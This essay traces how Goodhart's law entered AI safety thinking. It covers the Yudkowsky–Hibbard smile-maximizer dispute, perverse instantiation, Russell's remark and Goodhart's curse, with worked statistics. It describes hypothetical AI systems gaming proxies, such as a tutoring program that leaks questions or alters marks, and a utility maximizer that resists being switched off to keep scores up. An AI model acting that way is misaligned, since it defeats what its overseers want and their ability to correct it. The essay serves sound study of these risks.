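# How Goodhart's law became a central concept in AI safety thinking

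## What does Goodhart's law say, and why would it matter for AI?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it stands for once somebody tries to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Others have since applied it to school exams, hospital statistics and scientific citation counts. In AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, the law is a premise in a larger argument. According to that argument, people can give a machine only an approximate statement of what they want, and a machine that is good enough at reaching its goals will find the places where the approximation fails, with results that could be catastrophic. Goodhart did not make this argument, and part of the difference between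 it and his original remark comes from changes in the law's wording.

### From a footnote to a slogan

In the early 1970s many central banks began to base policy on the quantity of money, because past data showed that it was closely related to incomes and inflation. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that he and his colleagues estimated an equation that predicted how much money people in Britain would hold, given incomes and interest rates, and found it quite stable. The Bank of England used this result as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates alone could control the quantity of money if the equation held. The equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks, now free to compete, offered much higher interest on deposits, and broad money (the total that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted,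 until the Bank brought back controls at the end of 1973. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, continued to hold. Goodhart saw the same pattern abroad, where the measure a central bank chose almost always failed worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked in a footnote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...".

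In a later reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings to explain the mechanism behind it. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, less exactly, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. Ring sales would then no longer predict weddings or births, because the correlation depended on a custom that people could drop once it got in their way.

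The famous wording came two decades later, from other people. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up from him in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, where she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects to get one. McIntyre (2000) fairly credits her with a more succinct and general statement of the law, though many people now attribute her sentence to Goodhart himself.

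Strathern's sentence, in which any measure fails once it becomes a target of any kind, is more general than Goodhart's but loses three of his qualifications. Goodhart wrote about a statistical regularity, which is a relationship between two quantities observed in past data. He wrote about control, which in his case meant a policy-maker acting on banks and households that could respond. And he wrote only that the regularity would "tend to" collapse (his 1997 memoir drops the hedge).

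That is false if read literally. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures the temperature and targets it, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Davies takes the law to be about stand-ins for the hidden state of a complex system, and its practical lesson to be that one should aim at the thing one cares about instead of something that used to correlate with it. He allows that people also game direct targets, but treats gaming as a wider and more complicated problem.

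### The version that AI writers use

Writers on AI widened the law again. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much discussion of AI risk, the entry for the law covers any proxy that "becomes the target of optimization pressure". Its example is a story about a Soviet factory whose managers, graded on the number of shoes they produced, turned out large numbers of tiny ones. The managers in that story respond to a grade, but the definition does not require anyone to do so. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Three of the four types it distinguishes can occur without anyone reacting to the proxy.

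Suppose, for example, that a school gives a test to a thousand pupils and picks the ten with the highest marks. Some of the ten will be very able and some will have been lucky on the day, so the group's ability will on average fall short of its marks (decision theorists know a version of this as the optimizer's curse). No pupil changed their behaviour in response to the selection. The shortfall comes from picking the highest scores on a noisy test, and a computer program that searches a million designs for the one with the best score would produce the same shortfall.

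It is debatable whether this still deserves Goodhart's name. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what he originally discussed, and that wide use has perhaps left the term ambiguous. Goodhart's own work on machine learning still involves people who react to the measure. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a scoring model to honest data and then publishes it, as a lender might. The people it scores can then falsify their characteristics at a cost. Suppose that faking a characteristic by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, and that the model gives this characteristic the weight β. A person then gains most by faking an amount β/*c*, which inflates the score by β²/*c*. A statistician who knows *c* can calculate the total inflation in advance and subtract it from every score. The predictions are then as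 good as they would be on honest data, although people go on faking because anyone who stopped would score too low. So even in Goodhart's own setting, the collapse is avoidable if the person who sets the measure can work out how others will respond to it.

### The terms, with one example

The argument about AI uses a few technical terms, all of which the school can illustrate. Suppose the school wants its pupils to understand arithmetic. Their understanding is the **true goal**, V, which is what the people in charge actually want. The school cannot observe understanding directly, so it sets a test. The test score is the **proxy**, U, a measurable stand-in that somebody or something tries to raise. Under ordinary conditions U tracks V quite well, because pupils who understand more arithmetic answer more questions correctly.

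**Optimization pressure** is how hard a process searches or trains for high values of U. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple formal model, every possible state of the system has a proxy value, and a regulator permits only states whose value reaches some threshold; a higher threshold leaves fewer states. If the school compares two textbooks and keeps the one whose readers score better, it applies light pressure, and the winner probably teaches more arithmetic. If it searches every possible way of running its lessons for the one with the highest scores, it applies heavy pressure. The candidates now include drilling on old papers, leaking the questions in advance and having the teacher alter the marks, which raises scores without teaching anyone anything. The same test is a good proxy for choosing between two textbooks but a poor one for choosing among everything the school could do, so how good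 a proxy is depends partly on how wide a search it guides.

A **utility maximizer** is an idealized agent that picks whichever action scores highest on a fixed function of outcomes. Suppose one were in charge of the lessons and its function were the average test score. It would teach arithmetic if that gave the highest average, but if altering the marks gave a higher one, it would do that instead. It could accurately predict that the head teacher would be appalled, but this would affect its choice only if the head teacher might then do something that lowered the scores.

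No real system is a perfect utility maximizer, and developers commonly build AI systems by training them. In **reinforcement learning**, a program acts and receives a number called the **reward**, and training then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded kinds of action more likely. A tutoring program might give a lesson, receive its pupils' average test score as the reward, and repeat this many thousands of times. The reward is then the proxy, and the training supplies the optimization pressure. (For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) A utility maximizer consults its function every time it chooses, but the trained tutor may contain nothing that represents test scores. It has habits that raised scores during training, and these will include leaking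 questions only if it happened to leak some during training and the reward reinforced doing so.

### The risk argument in three premises

With these terms the argument that Goodhart's law makes advanced AI dangerous comes apart into three premises:

1. Any goal that people can give an AI system is a proxy, a U that differs somewhere from V.
2. Strong optimization of a proxy breaks the connection between U and V.
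3. When the optimizer is powerful enough, the break is catastrophic.

Every version of Goodhart's law bears only on the claim that strong optimization breaks proxies. The law applies when somebody is already using a proxy, so it cannot show that every goal is one. It also cannot show how much harm a proxy's failure does. For example, the LessWrong entry describes a hypothetical powerful AI that optimizes a generally good proxy for the things humans care about, and predicts that the proxy will break down, but does not predict what happens next.

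The claim that every goal is a proxy needs its own defence. LessWrong's entry says that a proxy can "at best partially describe your real goal", which is plausible if the real goal is everything people value, since nobody has managed to write that down. Davies's examples look like exceptions. A thermostat has a goal, and the gap between that goal and what its owner wants is too small to matter. A defender of the premise can answer that the gap is small only because a thermostat can do so little. The number of smallpox infections is an excellent measure for a health ministry, but an optimizer with far more options and no other concern could also bring it to zero by killing everyone. The ministry also wanted people to stay alive, but never had to write that down. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise depend on how much the system can do. AI systems with narrow tasks may still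 have goals that are close enough to what people want.

Goodhart's law, the claim about strong optimization, is ambiguous. When a proxy "breaks", optimizing it further may either achieve nothing or do damage. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent efforts to separate mathematically the cases where optimizing a proxy serves the true goal from those where it harms it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) does this by comparing how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the error that separates it from the proxy, which is to say the tails of their distributions. When the true goal has the heavier tail, strong optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, optimization becomes useless and then, in the worst cases, harmful, meaning that the expected value of the true goal falls as optimization pressure rises.

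In the school, the very highest marks still go to the pupils who understand most if exceptional understanding is more common than leaked papers and marking errors. If leaks and errors are more common, they account for most of the top marks. The risk argument requires that pursuing the proxy does harm, because an AI that pursues a merely useless proxy wastes effort and leaves the world much as it was. Strathern's sentence describes every target as failing, and doesn't mention that both the failure and the harm depend on the proxy.

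Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy, and that AI therefore makes them especially critical. This is a good reason to expect larger failures from stronger systems, but not yet a reason to expect a catastrophe that people cannot survive or undo. The Bank of England saw that its equation had failed and changed its policy. A head teacher who discovers that the tutoring program has been leaking the questions can switch it off and write a new test. For the outcome to be catastrophic, the program would have to affect far more than one school's marks, either before anybody noticed or despite their attempts to stop it. A utility maximizer with enough power might well resist being switched off, since a tutor that is off raises no scores. But that is a claim about what capable agents do to keep pursuing their goals, and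 it needs a separate argument.

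## How did early writing on Friendly AI reach the idea, and when did it take the name?

The worry that a powerful machine will satisfy its stated goal at the expense of what people wanted is older than any mention of Goodhart in writing on AI. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really want. His warning already contains both the gap between V and U and the condition that makes it dangerous, which is that nobody can step in once the machine has started.

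Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the worry into a research programme in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length work he wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used **Friendly AI** to mean AI that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far it advances beyond human ability. The last condition rules out safeguards that work only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain by force an AI that had advanced beyond human ability.

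One passage contains what now looks like a textbook case of a proxy gone wrong. A sceptic imagines an AI whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky, not much impressed, replied that the story is alarming because everyone who hears it knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. He argued that people therefore have in their minds whatever is needed to make that judgement, and that an AI that fully understood the same things could make it too. He also held that most stories about machines exploiting loopholes in their orders were anthropomorphic.

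Yudkowsky soon grew less confident in the work. He called it "confessedly incomplete" in a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky, 2003), and in a later one he could not think of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct (Yudkowsky, 2006). By then he was arguing the sceptic's side against someone else.

### The smile maximizer

That somebody was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin. He had published a proposal for safe superintelligence in a computer graphics journal in 2001. Hibbard wanted the primary emotion of intelligent machines to be unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness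 as a punishment. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict prices.

The dispute began in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. Hibbard complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" undefined, and that rich companies and governments would define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he worried less about who would choose an AI's values than about someone choosing a definition that would not do what they expected. Later that month he gave an example, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his answer. If an AI's goal is happiness as experts recognize it in faces, voices and body language, a euphoria drug would satisfy it, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

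By 2006 the mannequins had become smiley faces. Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, in which he quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether it would end with the galaxy tiled in tiny molecular pictures of smiles. When Hibbard objected, Yudkowsky (2006) explained the reasoning in an email, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People show a learning program many examples, labelled as smiles or as something else, until it classifies nearly all of them correctly.
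2. They build the finished classifier into a more capable machine, which now acts so as to get high readings from it. Happy people are V, and the readings are U.
3. While the machine is weak, it can get high readings only by pleasing people. U tracks V, and the designers conclude that the method works.
4. In this period the machine cannot make microscopic smiling figures in bulk, so the case never comes up in training and nobody labels such a figure "not a smile".
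5. Later it becomes powerful enough to make them. If the classifier counts them as smiles, a vast number of figures will outscore any number of happy people, and will also outweigh the frowns of everyone who objects.

This is almost the complete risk argument, though it doesn't mention Goodhart's law by name, and it doesn't depend on anyone gaming a measure. The readings are the machine's only standard, so by that standard it isn't cheating. The weak point is the "if" in the last step, which Hibbard challenged directly.

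### Did Yudkowsky misstate the proposal?

Hibbard (2006) made three complaints on the list. The first was that Yudkowsky's chapter discussed his idea alongside a much-repeated story, possibly a legend, about a US Army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard said he had never proposed using that kind of network. His second complaint was that little pictures would not fool a superintelligence, since by then engineers could build recognizers of human feeling that were better than any human. The third was that he had already replaced the fixed recognizer, in a 2004 paper, with two processes that both keep learning. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward is the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. The other learns how to behave, and its reward is human happiness.

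Hibbard (2006) made the second complaint more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*. He said the smiley-face story requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny picture from a human face. He called this a preference for drama over reason.

Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had treated two abilities as one. Telling two things apart is easy because the difference is in the data, but sorting them into the groups a particular person has in mind is harder because the data doesn't contain the grouping. In his email of 12 June, he gave an invented example in which the training set contains three smiles, marked plus, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked minus. The machine is then given eighteen new items, including two smiles and three smileys. One rule marks only the smiles plus, and another marks the smileys plus as well. Both rules fit the training set perfectly,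 and nothing in the new items shows which one the trainers meant. A superintelligence could see every difference between a smile and a smiley and still mark both plus.

This answers the charge of contradiction, at least against the hard-wired design. The classifier learns its rule early and keeps it while the machine around it becomes more intelligent. Extra intelligence makes the machine better at getting high readings but gives it no reason to change what the readings measure, even if it works out exactly what its designers had hoped for.

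It doesn't show that the classifier will follow the bad rule. Yudkowsky claimed that a network the size of a planet, given the same examples, would have made the same mistake about the tanks. But what a learner picks up from ambiguous examples depends on how it learns, and he didn't estimate how often learners pick the wrong rule. Elsewhere in the email he made a more careful claim, which seems right. He wrote that if you do not understand how the AI is classifying its examples, and its situation then changes drastically, "there is the danger" that its classifications will diverge from yours. His 2008 essay *Magical Categories* returned to the smile case and called it a fallacy to hope that a network will simply absorb the category its trainers intend. He compared this to training a network on won and lost games of chess and expecting it to produce winning play. Later programs did learn to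 judge positions largely from the outcomes of games, although the strongest ones also searched through possible moves. Learned categories have turned out to be more useful than he expected, so there is less reason to presume that a classifier will follow the bad rule, though there is still some.

Hibbard had a fair complaint about how Yudkowsky used his proposal. He had proposed reading happiness from faces, voices and body language together, and he had already given up the hard-wired version. Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger design, in which the AI recognizes emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning as people change, and counts a dead person as maximally unhappy so that it never gains by killing miserable people. He wrote that refuting a weak version only shows that the critic needed a weak version. Yudkowsky declined, saying that the 2004 paper had no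 introductory paragraph as clear as the old one, but he promised a footnote.

He also thought the new design made no difference. Tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would satisfy an AI that learns from agreement, just as tiny faces would satisfy one that learns from smiles. This argument is a little hasty, because the 2004 design counts only the agreement of recognized humans. The speakers would first have to pass as people, and the people the AI already recognizes could object while it was still too weak to ignore them. But the design still relies on those people noticing the error in time.

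In a 2003 reply, Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky's argument "can be applied against any grounded defintion of values", meaning any definition in terms of things a machine can observe. Hibbard took this as a reason to reject the argument, but Yudkowsky could accept it as the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that every goal people can give a machine is a proxy. Hibbard thought the gap would close by itself as an AI learned. A baby begins by responding to its mother's warmth, milk and smiles, and ends up caring about the mother. Hibbard was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This example rather helps Yudkowsky's side, because Hibbard cares about his wife herself, and the sound of her voice matters to him as a sign of how she is. Human brains make the step from the sign to the person, but the two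 men disagreed about whether a machine rewarded for the sound would make it too.

Both camps thought advanced AI was dangerous. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute wrote that he and Hibbard both saw artificial general intelligence as an existential risk.

### Wishes and fragile values

In the smile case, smiles may just have been a bad choice of goal, and a more careful designer might have found a better one. Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in a series of essays.

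*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes some outcomes more probable and others less. In its example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot reach her. The pump does not understand English but can match patterns, so you show it a photograph of her and ask for a large distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which satisfies the request. If you add that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and you could go on adding conditions for a long time. The essay concludes that a genie is safe only if it is too weak to do much harm or if you could say to it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

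In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that his point is how much information it takes to specify what a superintelligence should *want*, and that this has no bearing on what one could predict or understand. He was rejecting the idea, which readers have often taken as the moral, that a machine will misunderstand its instructions. The distinction is useful, but his earlier writing did not always keep to it. In 2008 he wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was communication, because no set of training examples could fully mark out a category such as "good". If that is the problem, then AI that learns such categories well would help, provided it learned them before it was too powerful to correct.

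*Value is Fragile*, from 2009, adds that a nearly correct specification can still produce a future missing nearly all value. A mind with every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience available and repeat it for the rest of time. Yudkowsky has made the same point about an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness: as the description is altered, the value of the future that an AI builds from it falls rapidly.

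The risk argument depends on something like this to get from a broken proxy to a disaster. If value is fragile, even a small difference between U and V is enough under strong optimization. But the boredom case is a thought experiment, and it removes one whole component of human values, which is an unusual kind of small error. The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that the usual examples are all of this kind. Any two people differ a little in what they value, and it is far from clear that a future built to one person's taste would be worthless to the other. An example with a missing component shows that some small errors would be fatal, but not what share of them would be, or which ones a training process is likely to make.

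Yudkowsky (2011) combined these arguments in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a paper for an academic conference. He observed that when people first hear of the problem, they tend either to propose a simple design as a solution or to reject the whole idea of constraining our creations. He argued that the problem can be solved, but not simply, and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection. In the longer version of the paper, he suggests that when Hibbard calls the smiley-face outcome "stupid", the word only means "ranking low in preference" for the person speaking, and that a machine with other preferences would not see it that way. The conference paper's references include Hibbard twice but not Goodhart, although by 2011 Goodhart's law had been discussed on Yudkowsky's own forum for a year.

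### The name arrives in 2010

On 13 March 2010 a pseudonymous member of LessWrong published a short post about the importance of Goodhart's law, which another reader later credited as the site's first discussion of the problem by name. No earlier use of the name by Yudkowsky or on SL4 has been found, and it does not appear in the emails with Hibbard described above. A comment on an older Yudkowsky essay links to Goodhart's law, but a reader may well have added it after the 2010 post.

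The post is mostly about institutions. Superiors want G, which they cannot state precisely, so they give their subordinates a simpler proxy, G\*. A few conscientious people pursue G itself, but most pursue G\*. Because G\* is simpler, the people and organizations that pursue it alone outcompete those that try to serve both, and over time success at G\* becomes poor evidence of G. This selection by competition is a more specific mechanism than the slogan offers, and it operates even if nobody sets out to cheat.

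The author discusses AI only among the remedies. These include balanced scorecards, human discretion, small workgroups and strict hierarchy, but the author prefers **coherent extrapolated volition**, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. If it gave a full definition of G, there would be no need for a G\*. One commenter replied that until somebody designed it properly, the proposal was a black box that everyone agreed to call good. Another doubted that optimizing G\* must reduce its correlation with G, and said the mathematics was not obvious. A third extended the law from managers setting targets to a process that builds minds. In this commenter's example, evolution selects for reproduction and gave creatures pleasure and pain as rough guides, but humans pursue the pleasure for its own sake.

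In May 2010 Alexandros Marinos followed with a post, asking in its title whether Google was "paperclipping the web". The phrase alludes to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. Marinos was describing what he called optimization by proxy. A search engine cannot measure a page's quality, so it relies on signs of quality such as links from other sites, and site owners then manufacture those signs. The optimizer here is software, but people's behavior makes its proxy unreliable, as it did at the Bank of England.

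A third piece, written in 2010, restates Goodhart's law for a very powerful machine instead of for people. The machine learns its important concepts from statistical regularities, and the author claims that its actions will tend to break the connection between the concepts and the regularities. The author wrote the piece after discussions with two other members of the LessWrong community, left it unpublished for years, and then posted it with a warning that it was possibly of historical interest only.

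For example, suppose you ask a robot for a mango. Suppose also that every mango so far has been less than a metre across and contained at least a million strands of mango DNA, and that nothing else has ever fitted this description. The robot uses this description as its definition of a mango, and it can rearrange atoms at will. It gives you a small yellow sphere full of mango DNA, which no human would call a mango.

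The author thinks this differs from the old philosophical problem of how anyone can generalize from past cases to new ones. The usual solution to that problem is to prefer simple hypotheses, and the robot has done so, but human concepts are not simple. A short description can fit every mango that has ever occurred naturally and also cover a huge range of objects that nobody has yet made, only a tiny fraction of which are mangoes. A robot that picks from that range at random, or picks whatever is cheapest to build, will almost certainly choose something that is not a mango. This matters only for concepts that appear in the robot's goals. Strange categories are not a problem if the robot uses them only to predict the weather and its forecasts are good.

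The author sorts the possible remedies into two groups. The "be smarter" remedies improve the machine's grasp of the concept:

- It could simulate a human brain and ask the simulation whether each candidate is a mango.
- It could study a great many human concepts at once and infer how they are generally put together.

These work best for concepts that people agree on and would still agree on if they learned more. "Mango" is probably such a concept, but "happy", "moral" and "justice" probably aren't, and those are the words anyone would want in a powerful machine's goals. The author suggests that the simulated brain might also receive all the relevant facts the machine knows, and that the machine could consult many brains where people disagree.

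The "be weaker" remedies limit what the machine may do:

- It could be allowed only to move existing objects, or to make exact copies of known examples.
- It could act as the least powerful machine that could do the job would act, which presumably means fetching a mango from the kitchen.
- It could accept a candidate only if it scores highly on a large number of features that real mangoes share.

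Each remedy has drawbacks. Copying won't help anyone who wants something new, power is hard to define, and a machine that requires many typical features might reject a real mango painted silver. The author generally preferred the smarter remedies. But the argument depends on how the machine chooses, which seems to be another reason to consider the weaker ones. A robot that aimed for a typical mango, instead of the easiest thing to supply that fits its definition, would hand over something close to a mango.

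One reader repeated Hibbard's complaint, objecting that a genie that fills the universe with smiley faces has failed to understand humans and is therefore not a super-genie.

### Three statements from 2014

The idea continued to spread under other names. In 2014 a LessWrong essay explained why whoever ranks highest on one of two correlated quantities usually doesn't rank highest on the other. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people in the world are not the best players, because skill, speed and much else also matter and the very tallest person is unlikely to be exceptional in all of them. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.9, someone four standard deviations above average on one will on average be 3.6 above on the other, which is outstanding but probably not the highest. The essay never mentions Goodhart. One reader who regarded it as central to their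 understanding of Goodhart's law reported that they had failed to find it again by searching for the name, which was missing from the comments too. The essay describes a mild case of the law, in which choosing the highest scorer on one quantity gets less of the other than one might have had but does no damage.

In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term **perverse instantiation** for cases where a superintelligence satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In his first example, which again involves smiles, an AI with the goal of making us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers change the goal to making us happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom allows that the AI may understand that this is not what the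 programmers meant, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant. He thus states directly a point that Yudkowsky had taken several emails to explain. His example also avoids Hibbard's objection about recognition, because the grins are on real human faces.

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, stated the idea concisely in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask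 for, not what you want".

Suppose a school has thirty hours a week to divide between arithmetic, reading and sport, and a program draws up the timetable to maximize arithmetic scores. There are three variables, and the objective depends on one. If more arithmetic always raises scores, the program will schedule no reading or sport, because every hour spent on them is an hour less for arithmetic. If time were unlimited, it would have no reason to cut them. Russell's remark therefore relies on the variables competing for something scarce, or affecting each other in some other way. Neth quotes the remark in *Against Proxy Optimization* as the intuition behind a later argument that starts from a theorem of this kind.

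*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes the remark and observes that, even with the word "often", it is not obviously true. Maximizing one variable is likely to push others to unusual values, but an AI that only has to bring its variables to some ordinary level might leave the rest of the world much as it was. Minimizing variance can still be dangerous, however. If a program's objective is to be as certain as possible of making a modest number of widgets, there is nearly always something more it could do to reduce the remaining doubt.

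## What is Goodhart's curse, and does the argument for it hold?

In the stories of the smiles and the mango, a machine's goal fits both good and bad outcomes, and the machine ends up with a bad one. Yudkowsky later gave a statistical reason to expect this, which he called **Goodhart's curse**. He explained it in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations that he had helped to set up. The article dates from 2017 at the latest. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) lists it under that year. On 24 September 2017, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2017), announced *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post by its researcher Scott Garrabrant that credits Yudkowsky with the term.

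The name "Goodhart's curse" combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from the study of business decisions that closely resembles an older result about auctions.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Suppose ten people bid for an item that is worth $10 to each of them. None of them knows its exact value, so each bids an honest estimate, which is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The bids are right on average, but the highest bidder has probably overestimated. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid averages about $13, and the winner usually overpays. This is the **winner's curse**, and experienced bidders allow for it by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Economists now use the term well beyond auctions. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) applies it to the policy that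 performs best in a randomized trial. That policy probably came first partly by luck, so its measured effect is too high on average, and the paper develops estimates that correct for this.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment grows with the number of options, because there are more chances of an extreme error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), which explained the curse to LessWrong readers, quotes a textbook's figure of about 2 for thirty options. For a million options it would be nearly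 5.

But the person in this example has not chosen badly, since nothing better was available. When some options really are better, taking the highest estimate usually finds them. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are some distance apart. If each step is one standard deviation of the error, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper, because of a simulation error, had made the disappointment look much smaller.)

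The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar result independently with two colleagues. The curse is that a naive estimate of how well an optimizer's decisions will turn out is too optimistic. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer is not making bad decisions. The overestimate alone is not enough to support an argument for catastrophe.

### An example where choosing the best does harm

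Yudkowsky's own example has ten possible actions. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are right on average. He says only that one of the bad five will probably win, but it is easy to work out how probably:

1. The highest estimate among the good actions averages about 12.3, and it varies little.
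2. A single bad action starts at −20, so it needs an error of more than about 32 to beat that. With a standard deviation of 100, this happens about 37% of the time.
3. All five bad actions fall short only about 10% of the time (0.63 multiplied by itself five times).
4. A bad action therefore wins about 90% of the time, and the expected true value of the choice is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10, or about −17.

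Picking an action at random would give −5 on average, so in this example choosing the action with the highest estimate does worse than ignoring the estimates. The result depends on how many actions are compared. With one action of each kind, the bad one has the higher estimate 38% of the time and the expected value is about −1.5, which is better than picking at random. With fifty of each, a bad action almost always has the highest estimate.

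The harm occurs because the worst actions also have the least reliable estimates, and the person choosing treats all the estimates as equally reliable. If every estimate had an error of about 2, the bad actions would almost never be chosen.

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy for the second cause. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a view of what such actions are usually worth, and pulls each estimate towards it, the least reliable ones most strongly. Suppose the prior in Yudkowsky's example has the correct average, −5, and the correct spread, 15. An estimate of 96, which is typical for the highest of the five bad actions, then shrinks to about −3. An estimate of 12.3 for a good action shrinks only to about 12. The good action now ranks highest, and a bad one would need an error of nearly eight standard deviations to overtake it.

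This works because the decision-maker knows which estimates are unreliable. Someone who believed that all ten had errors of about 2 would shrink them all in the same proportion, which would leave the ranking unchanged and the result at −17 again. Yudkowsky objects more generally that the remedy takes the prior and the error sizes as given, and that if either contains a large flaw, a wide enough search can be expected to find it. One of Muehlhauser's readers similarly asked whether the adjustment just produced a new batch of estimates with the same problem.

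Yudkowsky acknowledges other conditions that could prevent the curse. The estimates might be very precise, or the best options might be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty. The errors might also be mostly shared across options. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

### From mistaken estimates to mistaken goals

So far the person choosing has wanted the true value and misjudged it, but in Goodhart's curse the error is in the goal itself. Suppose people try to teach a powerful AI their true values, V, and the AI ends up with a utility function, U, that is right on average but wrong in places. An outcome can have a high U because V is high, because U overstates V, or both, so when the AI searches for very high U, the search favours outcomes where U overstates V. Yudkowsky compares this to a genie that seeks out the loopholes in a wish without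 being evil. The genie seeks them only because they are an unusually good place to find very high values of U.

An optimizer also has no reason to correct an error that is part of its goal. A business executive affected by the optimizer's curse would welcome Smith and Winkler's remedy, but an AI whose goal is U, like the smile maximizer, would have no reason to use a remedy.

Yudkowsky expected the curse to grow worse as AI became more powerful, because a more capable AI searches a larger space of plans and so can find and exploit smaller flaws. He offers this as a main reason to expect tiny mistakes to cause failures under enough optimization pressure. He compares AI alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want) to building rockets, where extreme forces destroy parts that would survive in ordinary engineering.

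The ten actions partly support Yudkowsky, because the result got worse as the search widened. But it could never fall below −20, since no action was worse than that. How bad things get depends on which bad options exist and how highly U rates them, and the statistics determine neither. At one point he describes the regions where U minus V is high as places where V is lower than U. That is true, but V could still be high there. If U rates an outcome at 1,000 and people would rate it at 900, U's rating is much too high, but the outcome is still very good.

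### Could the AI treat its goal as an estimate?

Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious reply that designers could build the AI to treat U as its current estimate of V. The AI would then try to correct its errors, as the executive does, and U would improve as the AI learned more about people.

He answers that nobody can simply tell a machine to estimate V. The designers have to define what it estimates, a formal target he calls T, and they hope that T means V. U then becomes the AI's current estimate of T.

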